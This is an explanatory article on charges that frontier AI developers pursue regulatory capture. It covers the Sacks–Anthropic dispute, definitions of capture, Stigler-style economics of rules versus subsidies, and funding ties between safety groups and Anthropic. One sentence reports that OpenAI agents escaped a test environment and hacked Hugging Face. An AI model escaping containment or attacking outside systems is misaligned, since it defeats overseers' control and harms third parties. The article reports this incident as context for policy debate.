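# Regulatory capture by AI developers: safety lobbying, rulemaking burdens and subsidies

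## What regulatory capture means and who accuses AI developers of it

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence leads to policy that harms the public interest. Social scientists have theorised about it since the economist George Stigler wrote on it in 1971. By 2023 it had become a common accusation in debates about artificial intelligence, usually against frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One version of the accusation is that developers spread fear of their own products to obtain strict rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. The opposite version is that developers have persuaded governments to leave them almost unregulated.

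### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", made the entry-barrier version of the accusation famous in October 2025. A day after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on how strange and unpredictable AI systems are, Sacks wrote on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traces the quarrel to SB 53, which California's governor had signed at the end of September. The law requires AI developers to be more transparent and protects whistleblowers, and Anthropic was the only major AI company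 that had publicly supported it.

The argument resumed in August 2026. Among other things, Sacks criticised the idea of a "FINRA for AI", named after the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. He said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was behind the idea, and that the label of self-regulation disguised a new agency that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that "it will become pure regulatory capture", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). The charge, as the journalist Jeremy Kahn explained it, is that Anthropic uses fear to persuade the government to pass stringent rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, and so eliminates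 competition from startups and open-source models. Kahn was not persuaded, and his *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026) also reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic favours rules that exempt smaller companies.

In September, Amodei (2026) called for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He cited an incident two months earlier in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Sacks, who by then had left the czar's job and chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied "go ahead". He argued that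 Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they demanded a regulatory framework as a condition, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that onerous rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle" because only established firms could afford to comply. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times alleged an American plot to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

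Much of this concerned things that had not happened. SB 53 was law, but the federal testing agency and the antitrust waiver that Sacks said Amodei wanted were only proposals. President Trump rejected the slowdown outright. Sacks's own words ("strategy", "bid", "will become") fit an attempt at capture better than capture that had already occurred.

The weak-rules version of the accusation comes more from academics. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms by which companies can bend regulation, then looked for them in 100 news articles. The articles centred on four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the global AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape the public story about AI and "elusion of law",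 their term for violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The argument that most often accompanied them was that regulation stifles innovation, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks says the industry is doing.

The figure of 249 counts how many times a mechanism appeared in press coverage. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. A chief executive's complaint about red tape is counted whether or not it influences any government.

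Some critics want stronger regulation but still distrust Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that every one of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf worries that the overseers would be weak, because evaluators with desks at Anthropic would either be paid by people invested in the company or earn far less than the staff around them and soon apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Sacks and Karpf both saw in the same essay an industry taking charge of its regulator, though Sacks feared that the regulator would be too strong and Karpf that it would be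 too weak.

### A definition with two parts

A usable definition has to cover both complaints without covering everything a company says to a politician. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, offer one with two conditions, and a case must meet both:

1. A policy outcome contravenes the public interest.
2. The outcome results from influence that industry actors exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms.

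"Outcome" here includes what a rule contains, how an agency enforces it, and how government sets up and funds the agency. Wei and colleagues list 15 mechanisms, among them lobbying, campaign donations, the movement of staff between companies and government, and selective release of information.

Both conditions must hold for a rule to count as capture. If a company persuades a legislature to pass a rule that serves the public, there is no capture, however hard the company lobbied and however much it gained. A bad rule that happens to enrich a company that never asked for it is an ordinary policy failure. The same test applies when a government fails to regulate. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, observe that the United States never regulated the problems of the markets AI now depends on, such as cloud computing, search and app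 stores. Whether that gap counts as capture depends on why it exists.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in a 2006 review, gave a broad definition of regulatory capture that covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, nearly all lobbying is capture, and the term is no longer an accusation. There are practical reasons to prefer a narrower one. Governments know much less about frontier models than the companies do, and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in Chalfant's *Debatable* (2026), argues that rules written without industry's knowledge would at best fail to work. But *Law Proofing the Future* also cites work by Thomas Metcalf that lists this knowledge gap, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the reasons AI is especially prone to capture.

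Popular usage of "regulatory capture" is narrower than scholarly usage. Wei and colleagues point out that most commentators on AI use it to mean that incumbents (firms already established in a market) support stringent rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Such rules are entry barriers, meaning anything that makes it costly for a new firm to compete. Technology can also raise entry barriers, and the cost of training a frontier model is a large one. Academic writers count blocking entry through regulation as capture, but they also include lobbying that weakens rules, deprives an agency of funding or secures exemptions from enforcement.

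Companies can benefit from regulatory capture without a new rule that keeps rivals out. Offshore oil drillers benefited because the Minerals Management Service, the agency that oversaw them, did not apply the rules it had. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. Federal investigators found that agency staff had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies they regulated, and that officials had rubber-stamped inspection reports. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) calls the agency a textbook case.

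The choice between the narrow and the wide meaning is political, because someone who uses only the narrow one can accuse a company of capture for seeking regulation but not for blocking it. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations for this reason, and they cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the accusers whose charges seem to serve their own interests. The firm's founders later helped to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates) that backs supporters of lighter AI regulation. Anthropic pledged money to a rival group that wants stricter oversight, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported. Because AI companies want different things, anyone who alleges capture needs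 to name the firms they mean.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars diagnosed capture far too readily, often inferring it from the fact that a firm had gained from a rule. They ask the accuser for evidence of intent and effect. The accuser must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. An industry can intend such a shift without bribery or even cynicism. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cites the book, also notes that the process need not be corrupt.

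The hardest term to define is "public interest". Wei and colleagues decline to settle which outcomes in AI policy would count, because the goals of AI regulation are contested and sometimes conflict. They note that social scientists have treated both monopolies and catastrophic accidents as against the public interest. The two accusations can therefore conflict even though they share a definition. A rule that lowers the risk of an accident may also strengthen a monopoly, and people who weigh those harms differently will disagree about whether the rule is a case of capture even when they agree on the facts.

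### Three invented cases

Suppose a country's leading AI company drafts a licensing rule. Anyone who wants to train a large model must first pass a two-year audit, which the company has already passed. The legislature adopts the text almost word for word. The company clearly influenced the rule, but whether the rule meets the first condition depends on what the long audit achieves. If a three-month audit would catch the same dangers, the extra 21 months reduce competition somewhat without improving safety, and the rule is capture. If the long audit prevents serious accidents that no less burdensome rule would prevent, the company's authorship is a reason for suspicion but doesn't make the rule capture.

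Now suppose a legislature is about to require AI companies to report dangerous failures. The market leader lobbies a committee chair, and the bill fails. This isn't capture in the popular sense, because there is no new rule to create a barrier to entry. Under the two-part definition, it is capture if the bill would have done more good than harm and would have passed without the lobbying. Both conditions are about events that never happened, so this kind of capture is harder to prove than the licensing kind.

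In the last case, legislators write the same reporting requirement on their own initiative. The market leader testifies in favour, the bill passes, and the requirement works at modest cost. The leader gets good publicity and may find compliance a little easier than its competitors do. This is not capture, because the public is better off. The testimony probably didn't change the outcome, but this would not be capture even if it had.

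### The charge as four premises

Sacks's accusation belongs with the first of these cases. Spelled out, it has four premises, and each makes a claim that evidence could count against:

1. Developers sought burdensome rules.
2. Their warnings caused governments to adopt those rules.
3. The rules hurt rivals more than incumbents.
4. The public is worse off.

The burden in the first premise is the expense, delay or restrictions that a law or regulation imposes on the firms it covers. The evidence that counts is a company's position on particular bills and rules, since a company can praise "regulation" in speeches and still oppose each bill that arrives. The premise does not depend on sincerity, because an executive who is truly frightened of AI can still ask for a rule that happens to suit the company, which is roughly Karpf's view of Amodei.

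The premise that developers' warnings cause governments to regulate is hard to prove, because governments also hear from academics, campaigners and voters, and react to accidents. If a legislature would have passed the same law without the warnings, the law is not evidence of capture, even if the developers wanted it.

Whether rules hurt rivals more than incumbents depends largely on how legislators draft them. Many AI laws apply only above a coverage threshold, set by revenue, training cost or computing power. A high threshold can exempt startups while still covering incumbents. It may help less for a well-funded challenger just above the threshold, or for the developer of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), who cannot recall the model after release.

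Whether the last premise holds, that the public is worse off, depends on what the regulation is compared with. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where industry influence has made a rule worse, but the rule still does more good than having none. Sacks tends to argue as if captured AI rules would be of the strong kind. A critic like Karpf could accept that Anthropic had tilted a law in its favour and still want to fix the law rather than repeal it.

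If any of the four premises is false, the charge as Sacks makes it fails, but other charges of capture may still hold. A developer that never obtained a burdensome rule may have obtained regulatory relief, which is the removal, weakening or blocking of rules that would otherwise bind it. Preemption, a federal act that stops US states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject, can provide such relief if Congress puts little in their place. Or the developer may have obtained a subsidy, which is public value transferred to a firm through grants, tax breaks, cheap credit or inputs sold below cost. In his September 2026 post, Sacks himself accuses Amodei and Altman of wanting, among other things, a suspension of antitrust law and an approval process that supersedes product liability, both of which would reduce the legal constraints on their companies. The charge that a developer sought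 weak rules also requires one premise fewer, because it doesn't depend on harm to rivals. Lax rules can benefit every firm in the industry while harming the public.

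## Why an industry might want rules more than subsidies

Sacks's accusation is puzzling because rules cost money to obey, and a company with enough influence to shape a law could presumably ask the government for money instead. The economist George Stigler asked why an industry would ever choose rules over subsidies. His answer depends on how easily new firms can enter the market, which people disagree about in the case of AI.

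### What an industry can get from the state

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. He treated rules that really hurt an industry, such as special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as exceptions. An industry may want four things from government:

1. Money. By 1968 American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies, which went even to airlines that carried no mail.
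2. Control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not let a single new trunk line start since its creation in 1938.
3. Control over substitutes and complements. Butter producers would like the government to suppress margarine, which people buy instead of butter, and to encourage bread, which people eat with it.
4. Price-fixing. A ban on paying interest on current accounts stopped banks from competing for most customers' deposits.

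Stigler's main puzzle was the American quota on imported oil. He put its cost to consumers at $5 billion or more a year, and thought the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner it attracted. Unless an industry can find what Stigler called an "acceptable device" for limiting the list of beneficiaries, a growing number of rivals will absorb any subsidy it gets. The airlines understood this and quickly moved away from competitive bidding for mail contracts. The leading universities never found a way to shut others out of federal research money, and Stigler expected their share to shrink.

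He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry, but that an industry would prefer cash if its "elasticity of supply" was small, meaning that higher returns draw in little new production. In the oil business, refiners wanted quotas because anyone with capital could build a refinery. The companies that pumped American oil would have been equally content with a tariff or a cash payment, because they depended on oil-bearing land, which newcomers could not create.

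Stigler's evidence was thinner than his reputation suggests. Some of it is striking. The number of federally licensed trucking companies in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, although road freight was growing fast and thousands of firms a year applied for new licences. But when he tested his theory on the licensing of occupations, from barbers to vets, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. The United States also dismantled much of its regulation of entry and prices in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecoms during the 1970s and early 1980s, according to a critique in ProMarket, which the University of Chicago's Stigler Center publishes. If industries could always get control of entry, these four would presumably have kept it.

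Lawyers still apply Stigler's theory to new technology. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that a few large companies have much to gain from a badly designed technology rule, while the harm to everyone else is spread thinly. It concludes that companies like Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. This explains who would win a fight over a rule, but not why the winner would want a rule rather than a subsidy.

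### How a costly rule can raise profits

A company can benefit from a rule it must obey if the rule hurts its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if none of them leaves the market, because rivals with higher costs produce less. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

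Salop and Scheffman modelled a dominant firm that competes with many small ones. The strategy pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant firm's own average cost. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, by ΔMC. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, the price rises by

Δp = ΔMC × (1 − σ)εₛ / [(1 − σ)εₛ + ε]

Here σ is the dominant firm's share of the market, εₛ measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to price, and ε measures how strongly customers' purchases respond. If the dominant firm has half the market, εₛ is 2 and ε is 1, a rule that adds $1 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by 50 cents. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If it has 90% of the market, the price rises by only about 17 cents, so a company with few competitors gains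 little from burdening them.

Many safety rules don't raise marginal cost. An audit or a compliance team costs the same however much a company sells, so it gives a company that stays in business no reason to produce less. Such a cost reduces competition only if it drives firms out or deters them from entering. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt mainly with variable costs, and they examine fixed costs.

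A fixed compliance cost can benefit an incumbent by driving out smaller competitors. In a hypothetical example, a rule costs every covered firm $10 million a year, and one incumbent competes with five entrants that each expect a yearly profit of $8 million. Each entrant would lose $2 million a year, so all five leave. If half of their combined $40 million profit goes to the incumbent, it gains $20 million, pays $10 million to comply and ends up $10 million a year better off. If the legislature exempts the entrants, they stay and keep their profits, and the incumbent loses $10 million a year.

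Small changes to the numbers can wipe out the gain even without an exemption. If the incumbent captured only a quarter of the entrants' profit, it would break even. If each entrant expected $12 million instead of $8 million, all five would pay for compliance and stay. Two incumbents that split the $20 million equally would break even, since each would gain $10 million and pay $10 million, and three would each lose money. So an industry with several leading firms has less reason to seek this kind of rule than a monopolist does, unless the rule is far more expensive for entrants than for incumbents.

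A rule can raise an industry's profits even if it falls on every firm equally and drives none out. Salop and Scheffman point out that a uniform increase in costs can have this effect where entry barriers protect the whole industry. Marginal cost has to rise by more than average cost, and customers have to keep buying at the higher price. A requirement that made every answer from an AI model more expensive to produce might therefore raise profits, but a flat annual audit fee wouldn't.

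Customers usually lose from these strategies because prices go up. Salop and Scheffman allow for exceptions where the measure also increases demand, as a safety standard might if it made people trust a product more.

### What politicians can afford to give

Politicians have their own reasons to avoid handing out cash. Economists of the "Chicago" school thought that political competition would push them to favour special interests in the least wasteful way available, while those of the "Virginia" school thought that poorly informed voters would let them use sneakier and more wasteful methods. *On The Form Of Transfers To Special Interests* (Coate and Morris, 1995) presents a model in which the Virginia school can be right. Voters don't know whether a project is necessary. They also don't know whether a politician wants what is best for society or wants to enrich a special interest. Giving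 cash would expose the second kind of politician, who may instead choose an unnecessary project that voters might mistake for a necessary one, even though cash would waste less.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) point out in *Inefficient Redistribution* that politicians can disguise a transfer only as a policy that would make sense in some circumstances, since voters would see through anything else. AI safety rules easily meet this condition. Many people sincerely believe in the danger, and they can end up supporting the same rule as companies that profit from it, an alliance that the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists". But subsidies can meet the condition too. The disguised transfer in Coate and Morris's model is public spending, and a government can justify a tax break for data centres by citing jobs or national security. The model therefore gives politicians a reason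 to avoid open gifts, but no particular reason to prefer rules to subsidies.

Acemoglu and Robinson mention a better reason to prefer rules, which is that they last longer. In the United States, congressional appropriations expire after two years, while tariffs and regulations stay in force until someone repeals them. A company that expects to lose influence would therefore prefer a rule. Their own theory, however, is about groups that want newcomers because a larger group has more political power later. Farmers, for example, may prefer price supports, which attract people into farming, to payments reserved for existing farmers. Group size probably matters less for AI developers, who employ too few people to win elections with their votes.

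Even an industry that wins doesn't get everything it wants. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, imagined a politician whose support, M, depends on the price of a product, p, and on the industry's profit, π. High prices lose votes among customers and high profits win support from the industry. The politician does best at the price where

(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p

The left side is the support gained from the extra profit at a slightly higher price, and the right side is the support lost among customers. At the price that maximises profit, dπ/dp is zero, so a small cut barely reduces the industry's profit and still pleases customers. A vote-seeking politician will therefore set the price somewhat below that level, unless customers don't react to prices at all. Peltzman concluded that a cartel's members would earn less if government organised it than if they could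 organise it themselves.

Small firms also get a share. Stigler noticed that the smallest American refiners received oil import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. He thought this pattern was typical of regulation in industries with many firms, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. This is a serious problem for the entry-barrier theory when applied to AI, because an exemption for startups is a natural concession for a legislature to make. In the example above, that exemption turns the incumbent's $10 million gain into a $10 million loss.

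Peltzman's model has mixed implications for AI. He expected politicians to gain least from regulating oligopolies, because their prices already lie between the competitive and monopoly levels. That would make frontier AI, where a handful of companies lead, a less likely target for regulation. But he also noticed that new regulation had often come to fast-growing industries, and he expected regulation to lean towards consumers in good times and producers in bad ones. His predictions are about prices and profits, so they apply only loosely to safety rules.

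### When entry is already expensive

Suppose the government in the example instead offers a subsidy of $20 million a year, divided equally among all the firms in the market. A new firm that is just good enough to qualify would lose $2 million a year without the subsidy. New firms enter until each share falls to $2 million, so the market ends up with ten firms and the incumbent collects only a tenth of the fund.

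Now suppose entry costs $5 billion. No company would spend that much to get part of $20 million a year, so the incumbent keeps the whole fund. A rule would cost the incumbent $10 million and bring it nothing, because there are no entrants to drive out.

| Policy | Incumbent's yearly result if entry is cheap | Incumbent's yearly result if entry costs billions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that costs each covered firm $10m | +$10m | −$10m |
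| Same rule, with entrants exempt | −$10m | −$10m |
| $20m fund, shared equally | +$2m | +$20m |

An incumbent prefers rules if entry is cheap and subsidies if entry is expensive. Stigler argued that an industry prefers rules when newcomers could compete a subsidy away, so his argument is much weaker where technology already keeps newcomers out.

Entry at the frontier of AI is expensive. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the cost of training frontier models had been growing about 2.4 times a year, or almost 14-fold in three years. In April 2024 Dario Amodei projected that the cost would reach $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. A newcomer also has few suppliers to buy from. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at between 80 and 95%. Only one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes those chips, and only one,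 ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines needed to make the smallest ones. Three companies dominate cloud computing.

A $10 million compliance cost is 0.2% of a $5 billion training budget, so it won't keep a company that can raise $5 billion out of the market. Delay or the refusal of a licence could, so the kind of rule matters more than the cost of compliance.

A leading developer may also be able to keep rivals out without help from government. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an incumbent that chooses how open to make its technology, knowing that openness makes entry easier. If entry is cheap, the incumbent can't deter newcomers by restricting openness. If entry costs are in a middle range, and under some technical assumptions, it does best by restricting openness enough to make entry unprofitable and then charging a monopoly price. If entry is very expensive,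 it can be completely open and still face no new competitor. Stigler thought private methods of slowing entry were much less effective than a licence, but a company can withhold its own technology without the lobbying a licence requires.

### Cheap imitation near the frontier

The best objection to this argument is that followers don't have to pay what leaders paid. *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, the source of those cost figures, argues that each extra dollar spent on training was buying less advantage over open-weight competitors, and that everyone trains mostly on text from the public internet. Followers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

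Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at about 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. But the engineer Sebastian Raschka found a slightly smaller gap using a different benchmark. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his analysis.

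Imitation also pushes prices down. Three years ago, output about as good as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost roughly $20 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process). It now costs about $0.40. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla gives open models much of the credit. A developer that spends billions to get ahead may have only a few months before someone offers something similar for much less. That gives it a reason to want legal protection, even though almost nobody else could afford to repeat what it did.

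How much profit the followers take is less clear. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 had open weights. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That figure predates the strongest open models. A more recent comparison of adoption shows a smaller gap, with 73% of large enterprises having adopted closed models and 57% open ones, according to Business Standard.

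The followers are large too. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reportedly raised more than $7 billion in one funding round, and Moonshot raised about $2 billion, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 is so large that Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* gives a related reason to doubt that open models can restore competition: their users still depend on the same few suppliers of chips and cloud computing. Imitation has opened up a race among companies with billions of dollars, and a rule costing $10 million would not drive any of them out.

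Open-weight models may threaten leading developers less as new entrants than as substitutes, as margarine threatens butter producers in Stigler's example. A developer worried about substitutes would like the government to restrict them. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House suggested that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then published an open letter against restrictions on open models, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* recounts. Microsoft, IBM and Dell were among the signatories. Google and OpenAI added their names the next day, but Anthropic did not sign the letter.

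Nvidia's position is what Stigler would have predicted. It sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so open models complement its product as bread complements butter. Google publishes open-weight models and uses its models to attract customers to its cloud business. OpenAI's signature fits the theory less well because its main business is selling access to closed models, though it has also released open-weight ones and signing requires little of a company. Anthropic's absence could reflect its commercial interest, since it competes with open models, or its consistent argument that they lack safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and biotechnology.

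### What developers should ask for under each theory

If technology already keeps new competitors out, one would expect developers to ask mostly for money and cheap inputs, such as tax relief, government contracts, land and electricity. They wouldn't mind a subsidy being open to everyone, since few others could build anything large enough to use it. They would resist costly rules, but they wouldn't object to a legislature exempting startups, because startups wouldn't threaten their profits anyway.

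If imitation lets new companies keep entering near the frontier, established developers would want licences that take a long time to get and limits on distillation and on releasing or using open-weight models. They would also push for coverage thresholds low enough to include their challengers. They would still accept subsidies, but would want the recipients limited by what Stigler called an "acceptable device", such as a security requirement that only a few companies can meet.

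The two theories differ most clearly over who should be exempt. Amodei's support for exempting smaller companies counts against the simplest version of Sacks's charge, in which the whole profit comes from driving them out. It is weaker evidence against a subtler version, because rules that exempt startups could still benefit Anthropic if they cover a company with $2 billion and a model three months behind. Where a developer wants the threshold, and whether it wants open-weight releases covered, are therefore more revealing than its support for exemptions in general.

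A developer can also ask for both kinds of help: tax relief for the data centres it is building now and restrictions on the models that will undercut it next year. Both theories assume that the developer cares only about profit. A developer that feared its own technology would want safety rules whether entry was cheap or expensive, and would want them to bind its competitors too, since their models could be just as dangerous. A request for rules that cover rivals therefore fits either motive. Fear alone is a weaker explanation if the developer also opposes a cheaper rule that would give the same protection.

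## Who lobbies for AI safety and why motive is hard to read

The phrase "AI safety lobby" covers independent advocacy groups that want stricter rules and sell no AI, developers that sell AI and believe their own warnings, and developers that use such warnings as a pretext for rules that suit them. All three can testify for the same bill in nearly the same words, so showing that a developer uses its warnings as a business strategy requires evidence beyond what it says.

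Advocates and developers are often opponents. By October 2025 OpenAI had subpoenaed more nonprofits than people had realised, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. The commentators Dean Ball and Anton Leicht were then urging safety advocates to accept broad preemption of state AI laws in return for federal rules on frontier AI. Transformer, a newsletter sympathetic to the advocates, opposed the deal, partly because it would vindicate critics who saw safety campaigners as "conniving and in bed with industry". But outside experts also join AI companies. Ball, for example, became OpenAI's head of strategic futures in June 2026. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* compares this flow to the revolving door between regulators and industry. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, political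 science or philosophy.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle took a government job reviewing proposed federal regulations. He expected to teach regulators how to cut costs, but found that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. He argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) that this was because a costly rule can have two kinds of supporter, and he used American alcohol laws as an example. Baptists campaign on moral grounds for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The two groups don't have to conspire or even meet. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and regulators are content because a blanket closure is easy to administer.

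The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and leading developers as the bootleggers. It calls many advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and says people who build AI may share their fears. But it thinks developers also have a commercial motive, because five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. R Street concludes that rules backed by such coalitions tend to burden small firms most, whatever the supporters intended.

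That conclusion goes further than Yandle's theory. The theory explains how a coalition forms, but whether the bootleggers profit depends on the law's terms. Sunday closing helps them because it applies only to their legal competitors. An AI law that covered only the largest developers would be more like a Sunday law that closed only the bootleggers.

Coalitions of this kind can also form against regulation. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), Susan Dudley applied the theory to her own years in government and to the first Trump administration's deregulation. She found the phenomenon universal, although the moral arguments that win vary greatly between administrations. In AI policy, people who sincerely fear that rules will let China take the lead could serve as the Baptists for a developer that just wants fewer rules.

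### The money behind safety groups

Some critics think the same people fund both the sincere advocates of AI regulation (the "Baptists") and the companies that stand to profit from it (the "bootleggers"). They point to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who were both early investors in Anthropic and are among the largest donors to AI safety work. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, as Wilcox (2026) notes in a hostile column for Blaze Media. In a Townhall column, Erick Erickson wrongly names Moskovitz as the leader of that round. Erickson says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of his column.

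Tallinn donates to safety groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among other channels. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and its partner Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Townhall puts Moskovitz's spending on AI safety advocacy at more than $1 billion.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes estimates that Moskovitz and his wife moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and that the stake was worth $500 million that November and was at most 0.8% of the company. At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Coefficient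 Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Moskovitz's answer addresses personal greed but leaves an institutional conflict, because a foundation whose assets rise with Anthropic's share price will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Tallinn has conceded that it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it, but his worry came first. Before Anthropic existed, Fortune (2020) described him as a donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which both studied dangers from advanced AI, so he can't have started funding them to raise the value of Anthropic shares.

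Critics also object to how the money is spent in Washington and in newsrooms. Open Philanthropy funded Horizon, a programme that places AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. In 2023 the researcher Deborah Raji worried that experts funded this way would push for licensing, and that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy said that Open Philanthropy and Horizon were separate.

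The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds fellows at outlets such as the Guardian and makes grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more. Protos found two awards from Coefficient Giving to Tarbell, totaling $3.7 million. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its money as of 2025, but says that donors don't control its reporting. Transformer is also a Tarbell project, and its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars reporters with significant conflicts of interest, such as a spouse at an AI company, from covering that company. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* suggests that the fellows' coverage is slanted towards pessimism about AI, but its examples include a Tarbell fellow's report that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient.

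### Whether METR is independent

The most serious accusation concerns METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and the main outside evaluator now working inside Anthropic. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) posted on X that METR depends on foundations whose wealth depends on Anthropic, and so could not risk damaging the company. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," he wrote. Sacks also called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

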